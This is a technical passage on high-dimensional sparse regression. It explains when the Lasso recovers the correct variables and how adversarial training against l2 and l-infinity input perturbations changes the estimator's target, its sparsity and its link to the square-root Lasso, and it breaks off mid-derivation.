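# Consistency and variable selection in high-dimensional estimation under adversarial perturbation of the inputs

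## Sparse regression, the Lasso and two ways an adversary can perturb the inputs

Sparse regression predicts or explains an outcome from a long list of candidate variables when only a few of them matter. In a typical example from genomics, tens of thousands of molecules are potential predictors of a disease, but *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009) reports a common belief that only tens of genes are responsible for it. The standard estimator is the Lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. By about 2009, statisticians had worked out fairly precisely when it can find the right variables.

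That theory assumes the inputs are accurate. Research on adversarial robustness instead assumes that an adversary shifts each input slightly, in whatever way does the most damage. The adversary can shift the inputs at prediction time or in the training data. How much of the classical theory still holds depends on which inputs are shifted and on what the estimator is supposed to recover.

### The model and the estimator

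The data are n samples of an outcome y and of p variables, and they follow a linear model with noise of standard deviation σ:

$$y_i = x_i^\top \beta^* + w_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The support S is the set of variables whose true coefficient in β\* is nonzero, and s is its size. The interesting case is when s is small and p is larger than n, often much larger.

Ordinary least squares cannot identify β\* when p > n. The sample covariance matrix, $\hat\Sigma = X^\top X / n$, has rank at most n, so there are nonzero directions v with Xv = 0, and β\* + v fits the data as well as β\* does. Variables can also be correlated in the sample by chance. Fan and Lv simulated n = 50 observations of p = 1,000 independent Gaussian variables and measured the largest sample correlation between one variable and the rest. It is of order $\sqrt{2 \log p / n}$, or about one half here, although every true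 correlation is zero. A few irrelevant variables can therefore take the place of a relevant one in the fitted model.

Searching through all small subsets of variables would be the direct remedy, but the search is computationally hopeless for large p. The Lasso replaces it with a convex problem:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \; \frac{1}{2n}\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|_1 .$$

The penalty adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. Because the absolute value has a kink at zero, a variable gets a coefficient of exactly zero if including it would lower the squared error at a rate below λ. The Lasso therefore estimates the coefficients and selects variables in one computation.

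### Prediction, estimation and selection

An estimator like this can succeed in three senses. It predicts well if $X\hat\beta$ is close to $X\beta^*$. It is estimation consistent if $\hat\beta$ converges to its target, which is $\beta^*$ in the classical theory, as the sample grows. It is selection consistent if the probability that $\hat\beta$ has exactly the support $S$ tends to one. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) uses a slightly stronger property, sign consistency, which also requires each nonzero coefficient to have the right sign. The paper points out that an estimator can be estimation consistent without being selection consistent, and vice versa.

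Which sense matters depends on the use. A document classifier only has to predict well, whereas a study of risk factors has to identify the right variables. The two goals can conflict even in a very simple case. In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) consider an outcome that correlates with one variable while all the others are independent noise. They set λ to the value that minimises the Lasso's expected prediction error on new data, which is the value cross-validation is used to estimate. With this λ, the probability of selecting the wrong set of variables tends to one as n and p grow. The penalty is too small to exclude the noise variables, but a larger one selects correctly.

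A model with three variables is enough to show most of what follows. Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated and relevant, and let x₃ be irrelevant but have correlation c with each of them. All three have variance one, and the true coefficients are β\* = (1, 1, 0). The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & c \\ 0 & 1 & c \\ c & c & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The values c = 0.45 and c = 0.55 will recur. The Lasso selects the correct variables at 0.45 but not at 0.55, although the data look similar at both values.

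### How large the error is

For prediction and estimation the standard requirement is the restricted eigenvalue condition, due to Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov (2008), in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector*. It comes out of the proof almost by itself. Write $v = \hat\beta - \beta^*$ for the error. Since $\hat\beta$ minimises the Lasso objective, its value there is no higher than at β\*, and rearranging gives

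$$\frac{1}{2n}\|Xv\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{n} w^\top X v + \lambda\left(\|\beta^*\|_1 - \|\hat\beta\|_1\right).$$

The first term on the right is the contribution of the noise. Suppose λ is at least twice the largest sample covariance between the noise and any single variable, which for Gaussian noise means λ of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log p / n}$. The noise term is then at most $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|v\|_1$. Splitting v into its part on S and its part off S turns the inequality into

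$$\frac{1}{2n}\|Xv\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{3\lambda}{2}\|v_S\|_1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|v_{S^c}\|_1 .$$

The left side cannot be negative, so $\|v_{S^c}\|_1 \le 3\|v_S\|_1$. In other words the error is itself nearly sparse: the part that falls on irrelevant variables is at most three times the part that falls on relevant ones. Directions with Xv = 0 still exist when p exceeds n, but they do harm only if one of them satisfies this inequality. The restricted eigenvalue condition rules that out. It requires

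$$\kappa = \min \frac{\|Xv\|_2}{\sqrt{n}\,\|v_J\|_2} > 0,$$

where the minimum runs over all sets J of at most s variables and all nonzero v with $\|v_{J^c}\|_1 \le 3\|v_J\|_1$. Put into the inequality above, it yields a squared prediction error $\|Xv\|_2^2/n$ of at most $9 s\lambda^2/\kappa^2$ and an absolute error $\|v\|_1$ of at most $12 s\lambda/\kappa^2$. With a slightly stronger version of the condition, in which the denominator also counts the largest coordinates outside J, the Euclidean error obeys

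$$\|\hat\beta - \beta^*\|_2^2 \;\le\; C\sigma^2\,\frac{s \log p}{n},$$

a bound that Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition*, credit to Bickel and colleagues. Somebody who knew S in advance and ran least squares on it would have an error of order s/n. The factor log p is the price of not knowing, and it is a low one, since p can grow much faster than n before the bound stops being useful.

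The condition is fairly easy to satisfy. Bickel and colleagues show that it holds whenever each entry of $\hat\Sigma$ is within ε of the corresponding entry of a positive definite matrix whose smallest eigenvalue exceeds 16sε. *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso* (van de Geer and Bühlmann, 2009) compares the many conditions in the literature and finds that a slightly weaker one, the compatibility condition, suffices for the bounds on prediction error and absolute error. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) adds that the Lasso needs no condition on the variables to achieve a slower rate of convergence in prediction error.

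In the three-variable example, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is $1 - \sqrt{2}\,c$, which is 0.36 at c = 0.45 and 0.22 at c = 0.55. It reaches zero only at c ≈ 0.71, where x₃ becomes an exact linear combination of x₁ and x₂. Because the eigenvalue is positive at both c = 0.45 and c = 0.55, the Lasso estimate converges to (1, 1, 0) in both cases.

### Why selection needs more

Converging to (1, 1, 0) is compatible with having a third coefficient that is tiny and never zero. To see when that happens, look at the conditions that characterise a Lasso solution. A vector $\hat\beta$ solves the problem exactly when every variable j satisfies

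$$\frac{1}{n}X_j^\top(y - X\hat\beta) = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta_j) \;\text{ if } \hat\beta_j \neq 0, \qquad \left|\frac{1}{n}X_j^\top(y - X\hat\beta)\right| \le \lambda \;\text{ if } \hat\beta_j = 0 .$$

Each selected variable has a covariance of exactly ±λ with the residual, and each excluded variable has a covariance of at most λ in absolute value.

Now remove the noise and suppose that the Lasso has found the right support and signs. The equations for the variables in S give

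$$\hat\beta_S = \beta^*_S - \lambda\,\hat\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*_S).$$

The penalty has shrunk the relevant coefficients, so the residual still contains some of the relevant variables, in an amount proportional to λ. An irrelevant variable that correlates with them also correlates with that leftover. Its covariance with the residual is λ times $\hat\Sigma_{jS}\hat\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*_S)$, and for the variable to stay out this must not exceed λ. The λ cancels. What remains is the irrepresentable condition,

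$$\max_{j \notin S}\left|\hat\Sigma_{jS}\,\hat\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta^*_S)\right| \le 1 - \eta \quad \text{for some } \eta > 0,$$

where η is slack that will be needed for the noise. The row vector $\hat\Sigma_{jS}\hat\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ holds the coefficients from regressing $x_j$ on the relevant variables, so the condition limits how well the relevant variables can reproduce an irrelevant one. Zhao and Yu gave it its name. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found essentially the same condition independently and called it neighbourhood stability. The stronger version called mutual incoherence adds up the absolute values of the regression coefficients, so that it holds whatever the signs of β\* are.

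In the example the regression of x₃ on x₁ and x₂ has coefficients (c, c), and both true signs are positive. The condition is 2c < 1. At c = 0.45 the left side is 0.9 and the Lasso passes; at c = 0.55 it is 1.1 and the Lasso fails. The exact solutions for an infinite sample are easy to work out:

| λ | Solution at c = 0.45 | Solution at c = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.2) |
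| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.430, 0.430, 0.127) |
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.9, 0) | (0.886, 0.886, 0.025) |
| 0.01 | (0.99, 0.99, 0) | (0.989, 0.989, 0.0025) |

At c = 0.55 and the largest penalty, the Lasso selects only x₃, because x₃ has a higher covariance with y (1.1) than either relevant variable does (1.0). As λ falls, the coefficient of x₃ shrinks in proportion to λ but stays nonzero as long as λ is positive.

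The irrepresentable condition depends on the signs of the true coefficients. If they were (1, −1, 0), the two contributions would cancel and the condition would hold for any admissible c, though mutual incoherence would still fail at c = 0.55. Zhao and Yu compared matching and opposite signs with c = 2/3 and 1,000 samples. With true coefficients 2 and 3, the Lasso selected x₃ first and never dropped it. With −2 and 3, it shrank the third coefficient to zero at a suitable λ.

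### The primal-dual witness

When the data are noisy, the argument needs more care. The usual tool is the primal-dual witness, a proof method that Wainwright (2009) sets out in four steps in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*.

1. Solve the Lasso on the variables in S only, and set all other coefficients to zero.
2. Record the signs of that solution as a vector $\hat z_S$ (where a coefficient is zero, any number between −1 and 1 that satisfies the optimality conditions will do).
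3. For each irrelevant variable j, solve the optimality conditions for the value $\hat z_j$, its covariance with the residual divided by λ, and check that $|\hat z_j| < 1$.
4. Check that the signs of the restricted solution agree with those of β\*.

Nobody could run this procedure on real data because its first step uses the unknown $S$. It works as a proof because, if $\hat\Sigma_{SS}$ is invertible and all the checks pass, the restricted solution is the unique solution of the full problem and has the right signs. If step 3 fails outright or step 4 fails, the Lasso has not recovered the signs.

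Both checks reduce to explicit formulas. In step 3,

$$\hat z_j = \hat\Sigma_{jS}\,\hat\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\hat z_S + \frac{1}{\lambda n}X_j^\top (I - P_S)\,w,$$

where $P_S$ projects onto the span of the relevant variables. Mutual incoherence keeps the first term at or below 1 − η. The second is noise with standard deviation at most $\sigma/(\lambda\sqrt{n})$ when each variable has mean square one, and the largest of the p − s such terms stays below η if λ is a large enough multiple of $(\sigma/\eta)\sqrt{\log p / n}$. A small slack therefore costs a large penalty. At c = 0.45 the slack is only 0.1.

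The minimum-signal requirement comes from step 4. The restricted solution differs from β\* by noise plus a shrinkage of up to λ times the largest absolute row sum of $\hat\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$, and any true coefficient no larger than the sum of the two may be estimated as zero. When the relevant variables are not too correlated with one another, the smallest true coefficient must be at least of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log p / n}$. Javanmard and Montanari note that no method can improve on this order by more than a constant factor. If some true coefficients are smaller, Wainwright's theorem still guarantees that the Lasso selects no irrelevant variable, though it may miss relevant ones.

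The same formulas limit the probability that the Lasso recovers the signs when the condition fails. If the first term exceeds 1 for some irrelevant variable and the noise is symmetric about zero, the sum exceeds 1 with probability at least one half, so the Lasso recovers the signs with probability at most one half. This holds at every sample size and for every λ fixed in advance. Zhao and Yu had shown for fixed p that choosing λ after seeing the data does not help either.

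When the conditions hold, the Lasso needs relatively few samples. For independent standard Gaussian variables, *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (Wainwright, 2006) places the change from failure to success at about 2s log(p − s) + s + 1 samples, or roughly 150 for p = 1,000 and s = 10.

The irrepresentable condition is a strong assumption when dozens of variables are relevant and the design has no special structure. Zhao and Yu tested it on random covariance matrices. With one variable in eight relevant, 68.6% of the draws satisfied the condition at p = 64 and 19.5% at p = 256. With one in four relevant, none did at p = 256. Random draws of this kind are a harsh test, and some structured designs do much better. For example, the condition holds for every s if the correlation between variables i and j decays like $\rho^{|i-j|}$.

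It is also a limitation of the Lasso rather than of the problem. Javanmard and Montanari study a version of the three-variable example in which an irrelevant variable has correlation a with each of s relevant ones. The Lasso includes the irrelevant variable when a exceeds 1/s. A two-stage rule, which refits the Lasso's selected variables by least squares and keeps the s largest coefficients, recovers the support for a up to nearly $1/\sqrt{s}$. With s = 2, the Lasso fails above 0.5 but the two-stage rule works up to about 0.7, so it succeeds at c = 0.55, provided one knows s.

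### Adversarial training and the two settings

An adversary adds a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to the input $x_i$, with its size limited by the radius δ. An ℓ∞ perturbation can change each coordinate by at most δ, while an ℓ2 perturbation has Euclidean length at most δ. For the same δ, an ℓ∞ perturbation can be much longer, because it can change all p coordinates by δ at once and reach a Euclidean length of $\delta\sqrt{p}$.

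Adversarial training chooses the coefficients that do best against the worst perturbation of each training input:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|\Delta_i\| \le \delta} \left(y_i - (x_i + \Delta_i)^\top\beta\right)^2 .$$

The inner maximum is over hypothetical attacks, since the learner has the true $x_i$. The formula has no penalty parameter λ, but ℓ∞ attacks act much like a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients, which connects adversarial training to the Lasso.

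In the first setting, the training data are clean and the attack comes at prediction time. Adversarial training is the natural response, but a claim that it is consistent must specify whether the estimate converges to β\* or to the robust target $\beta_\delta$. The robust target is the set of coefficients that minimise the expected loss under attack, which adversarial training would produce on an infinite sample. If δ stays fixed as n grows, the estimate can at best be expected to converge to $\beta_\delta$, which may differ from β\* in its values and even in its support. If δ shrinks with n, convergence to β\* becomes possible. Similarly, proving that the estimate recovers the support of $\beta_\delta$ shows that it selects the relevant variables only if this support is also shown to equal S. In the three-variable example, one must check whether, and for which c and δ, the third coefficient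 is exactly zero.

In the second setting, the training inputs are already corrupted. The outcome $y_i$ still comes from the true $x_i$, but the learner sees $x_i + \Delta_i$ instead, and the target is unambiguously S. The adversary may choose the perturbations after seeing the whole data set, including the noise, so selection consistency requires that the probability of recovering S under all allowed perturbations simultaneously tends to one. The perturbations also change the covariances in the irrepresentable condition, and a design with a slack of 0.1 can tolerate only small changes. Adversarial training was designed to protect a model fitted on true inputs against later attacks, so a learner who applies it to corrupted inputs needs a separate argument for why it should find S.

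## Exact population calculations: what a robust estimator converges to, and whether it is sparse

In a linear model with Gaussian inputs, the robust target $\beta_\delta$ minimises an expected loss that has a closed form. We can therefore work out the target and check whether its support is S before asking how fast any estimator approaches it.

### The expected loss under attack

An attack Δ changes the prediction by $\Delta^\top\beta$. The largest change within radius δ is $\delta\|\beta\|_2$ for ℓ2 attacks and $\delta\|\beta\|_1$ for ℓ∞ attacks, and the adversary picks the sign that moves the prediction away from the outcome. The worst-case squared error is therefore $(|y - x^\top\beta| + \delta\|\beta\|)^2$, where $\|\beta\|$ is the ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, respectively.

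The residual $y - x^\top\beta$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

$$\tau^2 = (\beta-\beta^*)^\top\Sigma(\beta-\beta^*) + \sigma^2,$$

and the mean absolute value of such a variable is $\gamma\tau$, where $\gamma = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. Expanding the square and taking expectations gives

$$L_\delta(\beta) = \tau^2 + 2\gamma\,\delta\,\tau\,\|\beta\| + \delta^2\|\beta\|^2 .$$

*Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) states the formula for ℓ2 attacks. It measures the error against the noise-free value $x^\top\beta^*$ instead of y, which amounts to setting σ = 0. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) describes this convention as widely adopted. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) keeps the noise and gives the formula for both kinds of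 attack. Whether the noise is kept affects whether the target can equal β\*.

### The target under ℓ2 attacks

Setting the gradient of $L_\delta$ to zero and collecting terms gives

$$\Sigma(\beta^* - \beta) = \kappa\beta, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\delta^2 + \gamma\delta\,\tau/\|\beta\|_2}{1 + \gamma\delta\,\|\beta\|_2/\tau},$$

so the target is

$$\beta_\delta = (\Sigma + \kappa I)^{-1}\Sigma\beta^* .$$

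Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, would give this solution on an infinite sample. Since κ depends on the solution, one usually has to find it numerically.

The gradient does not exist everywhere. Without noise, the loss has a kink at β\*, where τ is zero, and another at the origin. A small step v away from β\* raises the cross term at the rate $2\gamma\delta\|\beta^*\|_2\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$. The step can also shorten the coefficient vector, but that saves at most $2\delta^2\sqrt{\beta^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}\beta^*}\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$. If δ is small the saving is too small to justify any step, and the target is exactly β\*. A similar comparison at the origin shows when the best robust model predicts zero for every input. The two thresholds of Xing, Zhang and Cheng are

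$$\delta_1 = \frac{\gamma\,\|\beta^*\|_2}{\sqrt{\beta^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}\beta^*}}, \qquad \delta_2 = \frac{\|\Sigma\beta^*\|_2}{\gamma\sqrt{\beta^{*\top}\Sigma\beta^*}} .$$

The target equals β\* for δ up to δ₁ and is zero from δ₂ onward. For uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, the thresholds δ₁ and δ₂ are γ ≈ 0.80 and 1/γ ≈ 1.25 for any β\*. In the three-variable example, they are 0.62 and 1.49 at c = 0.45, and 0.50 and 1.59 at c = 0.55.

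The lower threshold disappears when the loss includes noise. With σ > 0, τ is never zero, so there is no kink at β\*, and the gradient at β\* is nonzero for every positive δ. For small δ the formula gives $\kappa \approx \gamma\delta\sigma/\|\beta^*\|_2$. Xing, Zhang and Cheng remark that the two versions of the risk have similar properties. Both have the ridge form, but only the noiseless version has an interval of δ on which the target equals β\*. Adversarial training uses the observed y, which includes noise, so its target differs from β\* at any fixed δ > 0. The fixed-point equations in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) confirm this for uncorrelated inputs, since they give strictly positive shrinkage whenever δ and σ are positive.

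### Why the ℓ2 target is usually not sparse

For c = 0.45, where the Lasso selects correctly, and κ = 0.5, which corresponds to δ ≈ 0.90 in the noise-free risk, the target is about (0.59, 0.59, 0.24). The irrelevant variable gets a substantial coefficient even though the sample is infinite and the adversary does not alter the training data.

To see why, we can start from a model (b, b, 0) that uses only the relevant variables, add ε to the coefficient of x₃, and subtract cε from each of the other two. The prediction changes by $\varepsilon(x_3 - cx_1 - cx_2)$, which is uncorrelated with x₁ and x₂ because (c, c) are the coefficients from regressing x₃ on them. The squared prediction error therefore rises only in proportion to ε². The squared length of the coefficient vector falls by about 4cbε, which is much larger than the rise in error when ε is small. So if c is positive, putting some weight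 on x₃ always lowers the robust estimator's loss, however weak the correlation.

The same swap for an irrelevant variable j in a general model saves nothing at first order only if

$$\Sigma_{jS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\beta_{\delta,S} = 0 .$$

The same row vector appears in the irrepresentable condition, but this condition requires an exact zero rather than just a number below one. The contributions of the first two coefficients can cancel to give that zero, as they do when the true coefficients are (1, −1, 0), and the target then leaves out x₃. They do not cancel for (−2, 3, 0), so x₃ enters the target, although Zhao and Yu found that the Lasso could drop x₃ in that case.

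Xing, Zhang and Cheng note that the target does not inherit the sparsity of β\*, and leave open the exact relation between the two supports. Xing, Song and Cheng give a sufficient condition for sparsity. If the covariance matrix is block-diagonal, with the relevant variables in one block and the irrelevant ones in the other, then $\Sigma_{jS} = 0$ and the target is sparse. The relevant variables may still be correlated with one another. The condition is a severe restriction for variable selection, which is hard mainly when irrelevant variables correlate with relevant ones.

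### Under ℓ∞ attacks the target solves a Lasso

For ℓ∞ attacks Xing, Song and Cheng give the population loss

$$L_\delta(\beta) = \tau^2 + 2\gamma\,\delta\,\tau\,\|\beta\|_1 + \delta^2\|\beta\|_1^2$$

and remark that it overlaps in effect with the Lasso, since both involve $\|\beta\|_1$. The connection is in fact closer. What follows is a derivation from the published formula, not a quoted theorem.

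The loss increases in τ and in $\|\beta\|_1$. Suppose the target has $\|\beta_\delta\|_1 = t$. If some other vector had an absolute sum of at most t and a smaller prediction error, it would have a lower loss, which is impossible. So $\beta_\delta$ minimises $(\beta-\beta^*)^\top\Sigma(\beta-\beta^*)$ among all β with $\|\beta\|_1 \le t$, and this is the Lasso in its constrained form, with the true covariance matrix in place of the sample one. The gradient gives the corresponding penalty. With noise in the loss, and as long as the target is not zero,

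$$\Sigma(\beta^* - \beta_\delta) = \lambda_\delta\, z, \qquad \lambda_\delta = \delta\tau\;\frac{\gamma\tau + \delta\|\beta_\delta\|_1}{\tau + \gamma\delta\|\beta_\delta\|_1},$$

where $z_j$ is the sign of a nonzero coefficient and lies between −1 and 1 for a zero one. These are the optimality conditions of a Lasso with penalty $\lambda_\delta$. The fraction always lies between γ and 1/γ, so the effective penalty is between 0.80 and 1.25 times δτ. In other words it is roughly the attack radius times the standard deviation of the residual.

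The irrepresentable condition, applied to Σ, therefore determines which irrelevant variables enter the target. If mutual incoherence holds, none enters at any δ. If the condition holds only for the true signs, none enters as long as δ is small enough for the relevant coefficients to keep their signs. The relevant coefficients then shrink as they do in the noise-free Lasso, with $\lambda_\delta$ in place of λ and Σ in place of $\hat\Sigma$.

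The earlier swap explains the difference from ℓ2 attacks. In the example, one unit of weight on x₃ replaces c units on each of x₁ and x₂. This changes the sum of the absolute weights by 1 − 2c per unit, so the swap lowers the sum only if 2c > 1.

Solving both sets of equations numerically for σ = 1 gives these targets:

| Attack | δ | Target at c = 0.45 | Target at c = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.1 | (0.90, 0.90, 0.08) | (0.86, 0.86, 0.14) |
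| ℓ2 | 0.5 | (0.55, 0.55, 0.25) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.34) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | (0.91, 0.91, 0) | (0.90, 0.90, 0.02) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | (0.42, 0.42, 0) | (0.34, 0.34, 0.15) |

Only one of the four combinations of attack and correlation keeps the support, and it does so at both radii.

An ℓ∞ attack can also remove relevant variables from the target. If the inputs are uncorrelated and $x_j$ has variance $v_j$, the Lasso conditions reduce to soft-thresholding, which moves each true coefficient towards zero by $\lambda_\delta/v_j$ and sets it to exactly zero if its magnitude is smaller than that. In *Robust Linear Regression*, Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) obtained the same form by minimising a simpler expression that is always between 1 and 1.1124 times the noise-free risk. They describe the result as a kind of feature selection.

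In a second paper, *Robust Linear Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) construct an example where the true coefficient vector β\* is far from optimal under attack. The inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the true coefficients are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/p, and δ shrinks like 1/log p. As p grows, the adversarial risk of β\* stays roughly constant, while the optimal risk goes to zero if the noise variance does too. The many small coefficients hardly improve prediction, but together they let the adversary do much more damage. For p = 10,000, δ = 1/log p ≈ 0.11 and no noise, the formula gives β\* an adversarial risk of 1.13. Keeping the first 20 coefficients and setting the rest to zero lowers it to 0.34.

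Even a strictly sparse β\* with equal coefficients becomes vulnerable to ℓ∞ perturbations when s is large. With uncorrelated inputs, no noise and s coefficients equal to one, the two ℓ∞ thresholds are $\gamma/\sqrt{s}$ and $1/(\gamma\sqrt{s})$. At s = 100, the target is β\* up to δ ≈ 0.08 and zero from δ ≈ 0.125. The corresponding ℓ2 thresholds stay at 0.80 and 1.25 as s grows.

### The price in accuracy on clean inputs

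The standard risk, meaning the expected squared error on unperturbed inputs, is lowest at β\*, so robustness reduces accuracy on these inputs whenever the target differs from β\*. The formulas of Xing, Zhang and Cheng give both risks for ℓ2 attacks on uncorrelated inputs without noise. At δ = 1 the target is exactly half of β\*. Its adversarial risk is $0.90\|\beta^*\|_2^2$, compared with $\|\beta^*\|_2^2$ for β\*, and its standard risk is $0.25\|\beta^*\|_2^2$ instead of zero. The target therefore lowers the adversarial risk by ten per cent but adds an error on clean inputs equal to a quarter of the signal's variance, and it is not obvious that this trade-off is worthwhile.

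Javanmard and colleagues minimise weighted sums of the standard and adversarial risks, which gives every model for which neither risk can be lowered without raising the other. For uncorrelated inputs and ℓ2 attacks, all of these models are rescaled copies of β\*, so the trade-off affects only the size of the coefficients, and the support stays the same until they reach zero. For a general Σ, repeating the gradient calculation with a weighted sum gives the ridge form again, with a κ that depends on the weights. A correlated irrelevant variable therefore typically enters the model even when the weight on the adversarial risk is small.

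The size of the trade-off depends on the norm of β\* that is dual to the attack norm. Dohmatob and Scetbon study ℓ2 attacks when the eigenvalues of Σ, and the squared components of β\* along its eigenvectors, decay as powers of their index k. If the squared components decay faster than 1/k, $\|\beta^*\|_2$ stays bounded as p grows, and β\* is robust up to a constant factor. If they decay like 1/k or more slowly, the norm diverges and accurate models are not robust to small attacks. They also show that, for any attack norm, once clean error reaches a certain level, giving up more accuracy improves robustness by at most a constant factor.

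The trade-off is not specific to Gaussian data. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proves a lower bound on the sum of the two risks without assuming a particular input distribution. For a linear model with squared error, the sum is at least one third of $\delta^2\|\beta\|^2$, in the norm associated with the attack. This bound is much looser than the exact formula, but it shows that a model whose coefficients are large in that norm cannot have both risks small.

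How a method shrinks the coefficients also matters. Scetbon and Dohmatob show that, without noise, ordinary gradient descent started at zero and stopped at the right time achieves a risk within a factor of 1.69 of the optimum under ℓ2 attacks, because its path resembles that of ridge regression. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the same procedure can be worse than the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor, even when the inputs are uncorrelated. In that case it shrinks all coefficients in the same proportion, whereas the optimal estimator would set the small ones to zero.

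### Which variables count as the right ones

Under ℓ2 attacks with a fixed δ and correlated inputs, the target usually has a nonzero coefficient on every variable that correlates with the relevant ones, so recovering its support would be of little interest. Keeping only the s largest coefficients helps at moderate radii, because the relevant variables have the largest coefficients in every ℓ2 row of the table. This fails under strong attacks, because for large κ the target becomes proportional to $\Sigma\beta^*$, which is (1, 1, 1.1) at c = 0.55. In the noise-free risk, x₃ has the largest coefficient of the three once δ exceeds about 1.34.

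Under ℓ∞ attacks, the support of the target can equal S, but only if the irrepresentable condition holds and the relevant coefficients are large enough not to be shrunk to zero. In the classical theory, the minimum coefficient size required vanishes as the sample grows. Here, for uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, it stays of order δτ regardless of sample size, so a weak but genuine risk factor would never appear in the robust model.

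Letting δ shrink with n removes this floor, because κ and $\lambda_\delta$ both go to zero and the target approaches β\*. But it does not correct the support. With noise and c = 0.55, x₃ stays in the ℓ∞ target for every small positive δ, as it did in the Lasso for every small positive λ.

The alternative is to separate the two tasks. Xing, Zhang and Cheng propose first estimating β\* and Σ from the clean data, using the Lasso if β\* is sparse, and then inserting the estimates into the formula for the target. The first-stage estimate can identify which variables matter for the outcome, subject to the usual conditions, and the second-stage model is for prediction under attack. Under ℓ2 attacks, the second model will often use variables that the first one excluded. In the example, x₃ adds nothing to a forecast made from accurate values of x₁ and x₂, but it carries some of the same information,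 so spreading the weight over all three inputs reduces what the adversary can gain by perturbing any of them.

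## How a worst-case perturbation turns into a penalty on the coefficients

The formulas for the robust target start from the worst-case error of a single prediction, a calculation that holds without assuming Gaussian inputs or an infinite sample. Applied to the training data, it replaces the inner maximum in adversarial training with an explicit penalty on the coefficients. This penalty determines when the fitted coefficients are all zero, when they reproduce the training data exactly, and how closely they follow the Lasso.

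### The worst case for one sample

Write $r = y - x^\top\beta$ for the residual of one sample. Under an ℓ∞ attack, coordinate j can add at most $\delta|\beta_j|$ to $|r|$, and the adversary achieves this in every coordinate at once with $\Delta_j = -\delta\,\mathrm{sign}(r)\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_j)$. This gives the worst-case error already used for the robust target:

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \delta}\left(y - (x+\Delta)^\top\beta\right)^2 = \left(|y - x^\top\beta| + \delta\|\beta\|_1\right)^2 .$$

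For any other attack norm, the dual norm $\|\beta\|_*$ replaces $\|\beta\|_1$. The dual norm is the largest value of $\Delta^\top\beta$ over perturbations $\Delta$ whose attack norm is at most one, and for ℓ2 attacks it is the Euclidean length of β. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on this identity and extends it to other convex losses. For example, in a linear classifier with labels ±1, the attack lowers the margin $y\,x^\top\beta$ by $\delta\|\beta\|_*$.

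### Comparison with the Lasso and the square-root Lasso

Let $\hat\tau$ be the root-mean-square residual on the training data and $\hat m$ the mean absolute residual. Averaging the identity over the sample gives the objective of adversarial training:

$$\hat\tau^2 + 2\delta\,\hat m\,\|\beta\|_1 + \delta^2\|\beta\|_1^2 .$$

The natural comparison is the square-root Lasso, which Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang introduced in 2011. It minimises $\hat\tau + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$, with the root of the squared error in place of the squared error itself. Squaring that objective, and doubling the Lasso's, puts all three on the same scale:

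| Method | Fit | Term linear in ‖β‖₁ | Term quadratic in ‖β‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | $\hat\tau^2$ | $2\lambda\|\beta\|_1$ | none |
| Square-root Lasso | $\hat\tau^2$ | $2\lambda\hat\tau\|\beta\|_1$ | $\lambda^2\|\beta\|_1^2$ |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | $\hat\tau^2$ | $2\delta\hat m\|\beta\|_1$ | $\delta^2\|\beta\|_1^2$ |

Adversarial training therefore differs from the square-root Lasso only in using $\hat m$ in place of $\hat\tau$. The mean absolute residual $\hat m$ is never larger than $\hat\tau$, and for Gaussian residuals it is about $0.80\,\hat\tau$.

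This difference determines whether the solution is exactly a Lasso solution. The square-root Lasso objective depends on β only through $\hat\tau$ and $\|\beta\|_1$, so its solution has the smallest $\hat\tau$ among all vectors whose $\ell_1$ norm is no larger. If the residuals are not all zero, it is also a Lasso solution with penalty $\lambda\hat\tau$. The adversarial training objective also depends on a second measure of fit, $\hat m$. In the Gaussian population, $\hat m$ is a fixed multiple of $\hat\tau$, which is why the ℓ∞ target solved a Lasso exactly. In a finite sample, two vectors can have the same $\hat\tau$ and $\|\beta\|_1$ but different $\hat m$.

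The optimality conditions show where the difference enters. If no residual is zero and s is the vector of residual signs, every variable j satisfies

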